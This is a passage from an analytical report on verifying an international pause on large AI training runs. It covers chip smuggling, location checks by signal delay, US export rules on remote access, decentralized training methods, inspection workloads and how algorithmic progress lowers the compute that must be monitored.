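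Even the original million is far too many for a pause. At 40% utilization, a million H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in a month. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a verifier with a stock of 40 million chips to track would have to account for all but 290,000 of them (0.7%). For a run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period, the margin is 290 chips, fewer than one in 100,000. No estimate based on sales figures and company reports will be that accurate.

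For existing chips, a pause would therefore have to rely on declarations by their owners, followed by inspections, searches and tips from insiders. Hidden clusters would become a little less of a problem over time. Once the parties control new production, a hidden cluster's owner can't easily replace chips that fail, and the remaining chips fall further behind any new ones the agreement permits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, with production controlled, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, since no new ones could reach hidden sites.

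### How chips have gone astray

Chips are smuggled past US export controls even though those controls already require licenses and paperwork. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing that some of the company's chips had ended up there, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

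In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This appears to be the Super Micro case. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 H100s, which in a single cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 37 days. The charges are still allegations, and the equipment may have gone to many buyers.

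The accusations against Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, involve even larger numbers. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gathers press reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for Chinese companies. Megaspeed is also accused of arranging, through subsidiaries, to move hundreds of thousands of processors into China. If the true number were 200,000, that would be a fifth of Koopmanschap and Barten's unexplained million. Yet a tally based on sales could have listed all of those chips under a known owner in Southeast Asia.

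Chinese companies have also used American chips without smuggling any. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a California server maker. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Chinese customers, among them ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the machines. Aivres belongs to the Chinese company Inspur, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2023, but the listing didn't cover Aivres.

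The reporters pieced this together from thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, along with visits and interviews. Their work is encouraging for a verifier because journalists without legal powers were able to trace billions of dollars of hardware through several countries. But they published their account in September 2026, more than two years after the exports began in April 2024, and many training runs could have finished in that time.

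### Locating a chip by signal delay

The cryptographic challenge that confirms a chip's identity can also help to show where the chip is. A server at a known location sends the challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Light covers about 200 km of optical fiber in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

**greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2**

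A round trip of 5 ms puts the chip within 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km of the server. The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and every switch adds delay. An owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast answer proves that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy, so the server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time.

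The challenge has to be a random number so that the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The test fails if someone has extracted the chip's key. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so the same 5 ms would put the chip within 750 km.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 ms, it isn't in mainland China. Even from the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, an answer would take at least 20 ms by fiber. A 5 ms answer to a server in Hanoi wouldn't show which side of the Chinese border the chip is on, because the border is less than 200 km away. Export officials would need to choose server locations carefully, and near a border they would also need inspectors.

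The method is much less useful for verifying a pause than for enforcing export controls, because a pause depends on which building a chip is in and what it is doing there, not just which country it is in. A circle with a radius of 500 km covers about 785,000 square kilometers, more than the area of Texas, and a chip could move from a declared data center to a hidden one within that circle. Putting the server closer helps only up to a point, because each extra tenth of a millisecond in the chip's own processing adds 10 km to the radius.

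The method also fails under a shutdown, because every honest owner's chips would stop answering and silence would no longer be suspicious.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for confirming their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip, which would be the toughest option.

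The bill's supporters and critics disagree about whether the signals would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. According to Sputnik, three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it. Measuring signal delay relies on simple physics, so the main uncertainty is probably about keys, firmware and the cost of running the system for millions of chips.

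Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and lets the department choose which kind. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the schedule could bring chips back in time for the audit. The objection is sound, because an audit at a predictable time shows only that the chips were there that day. Random timing would add little work for inspectors.

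For a pause, the bill's coverage matters more than the timing of its audits. The bill applies to chips that are exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It doesn't require a mechanism for chips that stay in the United States, although many of the world's largest AI data centers are there.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is close to passing. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8, and the House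 could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Techkoll lists the Chip Security Act among the three measures in it. As of December 9, the act was not yet law because both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

### Checking who rents the chips

A chip that never leaves its declared data center can still train a model for somebody on another continent, so cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to check their customers. A useful record would include the customer's legal identity, the people or companies that ultimately control it, the number of chips it rented and the hours it used them. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks.

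In November 2026, the United States made them part of its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The stated aim is to stop restricted companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries, as Aivres' customers had done. BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency still collects comments.

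An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any overseas data center that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies based in the United States are exempt from that second requirement if the exporter files reports.

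"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 and 16-bit numbers,

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

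At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to be useful even under the strictest proposed training limits, at least for customers the rule covers.

The rule also covers some obvious workarounds. Separate data centers count as one if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single whole. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive needs a license at that point. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies before November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to get one. Comments on the rule are open until January 19, so details such as the threshold could still change.

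A customer could still rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, each of which would see only a small, legal account. A pause would require providers to report usage to a shared body that could add up the accounts belonging to one owner. That body would also have to identify owners who use shell companies and brokers, which is slow work even for tax authorities and banks.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Under a pause, this exemption would be a serious loophole unless inspectors checked what the chips were running, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

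### What export controls leave out

US export controls already require some of the records that a pause would use. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has set out how chip factories and packaging companies should investigate their customers. Factories and packagers must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted data center chip, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A registry could start from these files, exporters' licenses and data centers' customer records.

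However, those files are kept for export controls, which are meant to keep chips away from one group of countries. Verifying a pause requires accounting for chips everywhere.

| | US export controls | What a pause would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Restricted chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries | All AI chips, including those in the United States and those made in China |
| Changes after the sale | New users, uses or destinations that require a license | Every move, resale, repair and destruction |
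| Remote customers | Mainly companies from embargoed countries | Anyone who rents enough chips to train a prohibited model |
| Work on the chips | The declared end use | Evidence of whether they are training |
| Access to the records | The US government | All parties, or an inspectorate they trust |

Access to the records may be the hardest of these to change. The records contain trade secrets of American, Taiwanese and Korean companies, and the United States collects the records to limit China's computing power. China's foreign ministry has warned that the controls disrupt global supply chains, according to Inquisitr. China would have little reason to accept an American database as a neutral count, or to provide SMIC's production figures for such a count.

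Export controls also give some owners a strong reason to hide their chips. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips to an inspector would be admitting that it had obtained them illegally, and might expose its supplier to prosecution. A pause agreement would probably have to let owners declare such chips without losing them or facing charges. This would be hard to defend in Washington, since it would reward past smuggling, but without it, smuggled chips would be the most likely to be missing from the registry.

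Tighter controls could also make Chinese production harder to count. The defense bill would press American allies to stop maintaining equipment in Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll. That might reduce the number of chips China can make. But foreign engineers who regularly see the machines at work would go home, and China would have more reason to build a supply chain in which no outside company keeps records.

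## Verifying small clusters and training spread over many sites

Satellite searches, resident inspectors and production records work best when a forbidden training run needs a large cluster. A violator could avoid needing one by training slowly on a small cluster, linking several data centers that have the same owner, or pooling chips from many owners over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes large companies that train across their own scattered clusters from communities that train over the internet with no central point of control.

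| | One small cluster | One owner, several data centers | Many owners, pooled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | One ordinary building | Several large, conspicuous sites | Offices, server rooms and homes |
| Network traffic | Almost none leaves the building | Heavy traffic on fiber between known sites | Regular traffic on ordinary internet connections |
| People who know | A handful | Many employees and contractors | At least one at most locations |
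| Best evidence | Chip purchases and tips | Inspections and logs at the sites | The organizer's records, recruitment and tips |

### How training can work over slow links

In ordinary training, the groups of chips merge their proposed changes at every step, so they need a fast interconnect. Low-communication training lets each group work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023:

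1. Every group starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference shows how far training has moved each weight.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared starting weights, and every group resumes from the result.

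With M groups that exchange data every H steps,

**average change = (1/M) × the sum over all groups of (weights H steps ago − weights now)**

In the small test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, exchanging data every 500 steps cut the traffic between servers about a hundredfold.

Basic DiLoCo sends its data in bursts, and every group waits for the slowest. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into parts and exchanges one part at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes the need to wait for the slowest group. A central program merges the updates once a minimum number of groups has sent them, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

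Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. They divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number, this shrinks the data by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

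Each group saves most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next exchange. An uncompressed exchange would be about 290 GB per group and take more than six hours to upload at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s). A compressed exchange is 2 GB and takes less than three minutes.

These savings have two drawbacks. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and the average of two good copies can be worse than either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, treats this drift as the main source of lost efficiency in most of the modeled runs. Each group must also hold the whole model in memory, unless the groups split the model between them and exchange data at every step.

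### The largest decentralized runs

The table gives the main training runs over the internet. The FLOP figures use the standard estimate of 6 × weights × tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
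| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 groups of 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Covenant-72B was the largest published run of the DiLoCo type as of May 2026, according to Rahman. Its groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of no more than 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. The real links were probably faster, because uploading 2 GB at 110 Mb/s takes about 145 seconds, roughly twice as long as the average exchange.

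The resulting model is respectable but far from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Rahman cites an estimate that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 140 times Covenant-72B's total. But Covenant-72B still used almost half the compute at which training would become illegal under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

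Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the computing power used in decentralized training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, and that such runs were technically feasible at frontier scale. But it concluded that their developers were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. The computing power of the largest decentralized run has grown more slowly than 20-fold a year, rising about eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

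### One company, several data centers

Large companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train across several sites, such as access to electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run over about a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Another reason is hardware failure. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that a system working in lockstep spent 40% of its time on useful work. When the same chips worked as 16 independent groups, the figure rose to 86%. The method is therefore likely to become normal practice, and a company's use of it won't be evidence of cheating.

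Sites of this kind are easy to find. Rahman counts 23 data centers in Epoch's example, which works out at more than 400 MW each. Wording the agreement is harder. Miotti and colleagues propose a speed limit that would allow about 10,000 H100s in a cluster. In 100 days at 40% utilization, one such cluster can perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and ten working on the same model can perform 3.4 × 10^26, minus whatever they lose by training apart. A speed limit therefore has to cover all the chips that work on one model, however slow the links between them. The new US export rule similarly treats networked data centers as one.

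Inspectors would also have to compare records between sites, because each site's share could look like a smaller, permitted run. Closing one site might not stop the training, since the others can carry on. If inspectors suspect a violation, they should therefore visit all the sites at about the same time.

A company could also divide the work among medium-sized sites, which satellites often miss. Ignoring efficiency losses, 29 sites with 1,000 H100s each would reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Accurate electricity records would help a lot in finding such sites. Parshall estimates that a hidden group of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW and that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to conceal it, so inspectors could visit them all.

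### Why the draft agreement allows 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities if the chips have no more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to move to a monitored facility or be monitored where they are.

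At 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The drafters estimate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. Someone with 16 chips could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

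The drafters chose a limit of 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many. They doubt that anyone could reliably find clusters much smaller than 100 chips, so they already regard this limit as hard to enforce. They say it might still have to drop to eight.

The limit is weaker against further training of existing models. The draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in six months on their own. The memory limit provides some protection, because at the usual 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights but not one as large as DeepSeek-R1. But methods that update only a small part of a model need less memory, so a patient owner could still do a lot of illegal post-training on a cluster of legal size.

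### Pooling groups of 16 chips

In 100 days, one group of 16 H100s performs about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization. Without any losses, 19 groups would reach 10^24. Groups that train apart do less useful work, so

**groups needed = 10^24 ÷ (FLOP per group × efficiency)**

Rahman built a simulator that uses published experiments to estimate the efficiency, assuming links of 100 Mb/s. The estimates are 80% for two groups, 60% for seven and 37% for 34. The table gives the number of groups needed at each efficiency.

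| Efficiency | Groups needed, 16-bit numbers | Groups needed, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 10 |
| 80% | 23 | 12 |
| 60% | 31 | 16 |
| 37% | 50 | 25 |

Efficiency falls as more groups join the network, so 23 groups could not reach the 80% that Rahman estimates for two. Interpolating between the estimates gives about 20 groups (320 chips) for 8-bit numbers and 55 to 60 groups (about 900 chips) for 16-bit numbers. At Rahman's price of roughly $800,000 per group, including servers and networking, the equipment would cost between $16 million and $46 million, which a medium-sized company could easily afford.

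These counts are for a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster. Under the draft agreement, every operation performed counts, including those wasted because of poor coordination, so the violators would break the law before they had such a model.

Rahman's own scenarios allow two years instead of 100 days. Two groups could then reach 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of equipment. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 groups and $31 million, and reaching 10^26 would take 4,706 groups and $3.8 billion.

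The larger scenarios are less alarming than they look, because small groups of chips can't hold a large model, so their owners have to train a small one for much longer than is efficient. The chips in the 34 groups perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training in separate groups reduces this to the equivalent of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, and using too small a model reduces it further to 6.4 × 10^24. In the scenario with 4,706 groups, 10^26 FLOP produces a model that a single cluster could match with 2.1 × 10^25. A violator with $3.8 billion to spend would probably find it easier to hide a few larger sites.

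The evidence is also much stronger for small networks. The experiments behind the simulator used at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion weights, so 4,706 groups is an almost 300-fold extrapolation. Rahman warns of substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the violators never run short of fresh training text. Networks of about 20 groups don't require this extrapolation, because Covenant-72B had that many. Each of its groups had eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents by Parshall's conversion, which is just over the proposed limit.

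### How the inspector's workload grows

The number of sites inspectors have to consider rises steeply as clusters get smaller. In 2023, Pilz and Heim put the number of data centers that draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, at between 10,000 and 30,000. By their estimate, only 335 to 1,325 of these draw more than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these estimates, point out that they cover only buildings already known as data centers. Posting two resident inspectors at each site above 10 MW would take at most 2,650 people. Doing the same at every site above 0.1 MW would take 20,000 to 60,000.

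For groups of 16 chips, permanent staff are out of the question. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal one. Inspectors would have to visit a random selection. If n hidden groups are spread over N possible sites, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one group is

**visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))**

The table applies this to a two-year search. The rows for 10^25 and above use Parshall's figures, which assume links of 1 gigabit per second and enough memory for any model. The row for 10^24 applies the formula to Rahman's two groups.

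| Training run | Hidden groups of 16 chips | Random visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 91,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

The workload falls as the run gets larger, because a violator who needs more groups gives inspectors more chances to find one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. An inspectorate of that size could probably rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24. If the violator trained faster, it wouldn't help the inspectors much. To find one of 20 groups before a 100-day run ended, they would need to make about 33,000 visits, a rate of 119,000 a year.

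If violators choose the group size and hosts that are worst for inspectors, rather than groups of 16, Parshall estimates that inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year for 10^25 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27. These figures assume that inspectors recognize a hidden group whenever they visit the right site. If they missed half of the groups at the sites they visited, they would need up to twice as many visits, or more than twice as many when there are only a few groups to find.

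A 95% chance of detection may be more or less than the agreement needs. In a simple model that Parshall uses, a violator cheats only if

**chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)**

If the gain from a secret model is worth as much as the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is worth 19 times the penalty, deterrence takes a 95% chance. A government that expects a decisive military advantage might value the gain at more than 19 times the penalty. Raising the target from 95% to 99% would take about 40% more visits in most of these cases.

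The calculation also depends on accurate electricity records, which rule out groups with their own meters. A cheating government could place 50 groups in ministries, universities and army bases and falsify the records, so foreign inspectors would have to rely on informants and intelligence.

### What finer-grained verification would require

To enforce the lowest limits, the parties would have to register individual chips as well as clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues only asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. But two missing groups of 16 chips are enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in two years. Those 32 chips are fewer than one in a million of the world's stock of around 40 million H100-equivalents, and no registry is likely to be that complete.

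New chips could make registration easier to enforce by reporting their location or by requiring a license that expires unless the authorities renew it. With such a license, an unregistered chip would eventually stop working. Most chips already in use can't do either, according to Rahman, and it may be impossible to add these features later. Violators could also mix old and new chips in the same run.

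Lowering the reporting threshold from 16 chips to eight would force violators to use at least twice as many groups, but it would also bring many more small companies and university departments under inspection. A memory limit is more precise. Without one, a violator could choose 50 older A100 chips, which together are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 GB reduces the largest model a group can train from 240 billion weights to 91 billion. Violators would then need about five times as many groups to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. Ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers stay below the limit.

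Reports from cloud companies would be more useful than reports from internet providers. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and pooled training may need other services from them. The groups in Covenant-72B, for example, exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Internet providers see only encrypted traffic. Rahman finds that training runs above 10^25 FLOP could use less than 40 Mb/s per group, which fits within the average American connection's 310 Mb/s for downloads and 57 Mb/s for uploads. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns but concedes that competent violators could probably disguise them.

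Slowing everyone's connection would work better, but at an unacceptable price. In Rahman's simulator, cutting the link speed from 100 Mb/s to 10 Mb/s raises the number of groups needed for 10^25 FLOP from 34 to 3,082, and the cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion. It would also take ordinary households back to the internet speeds of many years ago. Rahman rates the main options as follows:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
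|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A registry would plausibly impose a low burden if it covered only data center chips, but the burden would be much higher if even people with a single card had to report each sale, repair and move.

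Whistleblowers are especially valuable against pooled training because somebody has to install and repair the chips at every location. Parshall estimates that a network of 131 groups would keep at least one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians and building managers might also notice the equipment. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to chip smuggling, and a similar program could cover illegal training. Financial investigators could look for the purchases, since 34 groups cost as much as a small factory.

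Random visits would cover some of what the other methods miss. Finding one group might expose the others through its network connections, purchase records or staff. Inspectors would have to act on these leads quickly, because the other groups could keep training without the one they had found.

### Whether to include consumer graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards can also train AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, but the draft by Scher and colleagues could cover any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

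*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the best test so far, a 40-day run that trained Pluralis-8B. Unlike DiLoCo, the system divides the model into seven stages, so a graphics card needs to hold only one. Each batch of text passes through a machine at every stage, and the system heavily compresses the data sent between machines so that home connections can carry it. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, yet the model came close to the quality of one trained in a single cluster. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized H100 system.

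Its total output of 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days was small, equal to what 19 H100s would perform in that time at 40% utilization. A network would have to compute about 15 times as fast to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. At the same average contribution, that would take roughly 5,000 participants, and probably more, because a larger model would be harder to divide among home computers.

Recruiting 5,000 strangers in secret would be hard. Pluralis-8B was open to anyone, with a public dashboard that showed its progress, so an inspector could have joined. The company behind it, Pluralis Research, also ran central services that authorities could find, including one that admitted new machines and one that saved copies of the model. Future networks might do without such services, and Avraham and colleagues want models whose complete weights no participant holds. Seizing one machine from such a network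 would yield only a fragment of the model.

An agreement could leave consumer cards unregistered but make it illegal to organize a large pooled run on them. The draft already defines a cluster to include chips that are networked to work together, however slow the connection. The chips used to train Pluralis-8B would probably have counted as a cluster above the 16-chip limit, and the run would have needed approval because it used more than 10^22 FLOP. Enforcement could focus on the organizers and leave people who own a gaming computer alone.

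### Privacy and the risk of exempting small users

Searching for small clusters means looking through records about people who have done nothing wrong. Electricity data, for example, can reveal when somebody is at home. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued because Sacramento's utility was giving police the names of customers who used a lot of electricity.

A search for groups of 16 chips could be much less intrusive. A group draws about seven times the power at which Sacramento's utility flagged a customer, so a utility could set a much higher threshold and disregard almost every home. Parshall also notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes, and that inspectors could get administrative warrants. Readings from the lines that leave a substation would reveal even less about individual customers. A court or an independent body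 could require inspectors to check these readings first and ask for a customer's own records only if the readings look suspicious.

This approach fails for consumer cards. A gaming computer uses less electricity than many household appliances, so a utility could not pick it out without studying what people do at home. The alternatives are to register every card or install monitoring software on private computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable. A government could also use such a system to watch journalists or political opponents, and the system would be hard to dismantle after the pause.

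The risk of exempting small users depends on the compute limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the exemption adds little risk, because violators would need well over a hundred groups even with fast links and ample memory, and thousands under Rahman's assumptions. At 10^25, the risk is real but manageable within one country, where a few dozen purchases, installations and technicians can reveal the project. At 10^24, violators would need only two groups and two years, and an inspectorate the size of the American workplace-safety agency would have less than an even chance of finding either group through random visits.

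Registering household computers would not close that gap, because the most likely violator at 10^24 FLOP is an organization that can afford a few hundred data center chips, not thousands of gamers. Money and legal powers would be better used to track bulk purchases, enforce the memory limit and reward informants. If the parties find the remaining risk unacceptable, they could restrict research on low-communication training, as Barnett proposes. That would slow further improvements, but the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are already public.

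## How better algorithms lower the compute that must be monitored

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit allows better models every year. Barnett points out that governments would have to keep lowering the limit to stop the same models, and that unless they stop algorithmic progress, it will eventually be possible to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train one, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

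### How fast the requirement falls

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. The threefold estimate comes from work that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error depends on its size, the amount of training text and the year. The effect of the year shows how much the methods improved. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which comes to

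2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold a year.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

The sixfold estimate is based on what models can do. Tests of AI ability go out of date within months or years, so models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on one scale:

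**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and each test's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Because many models have taken several tests, the equation can be used to compare two models that never took the same test. Comparing capability with training compute across the years then gives a fall of about sixfold a year in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

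Test scores reflect what reinforcement learning adds to a model, most of which text prediction misses, so the sixfold figure is more relevant to a pause. But developers may tune their models to do well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

If the requirement falls g-fold a year, the waiting time is

**years = ln(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ ln g**

The table shows when smaller training runs would be enough to produce a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The first row uses algorithmic progress of 50% a year, the rate Parshall assumed under a strict agreement.

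| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^25 FLOP is enough after | 10^24 FLOP is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, and satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000. A hidden site could shrink to that size in about a year if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, or in seven months if they cut it sixfold. After about five years at the threefold rate, or three at the sixfold rate, a single group of 16 H100s could train the model in two years if the model fit in its memory. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of that size unmonitored.

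Governments could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, but it would soon be very low. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP within two years. Ten H100s can perform that many operations in less than three months.

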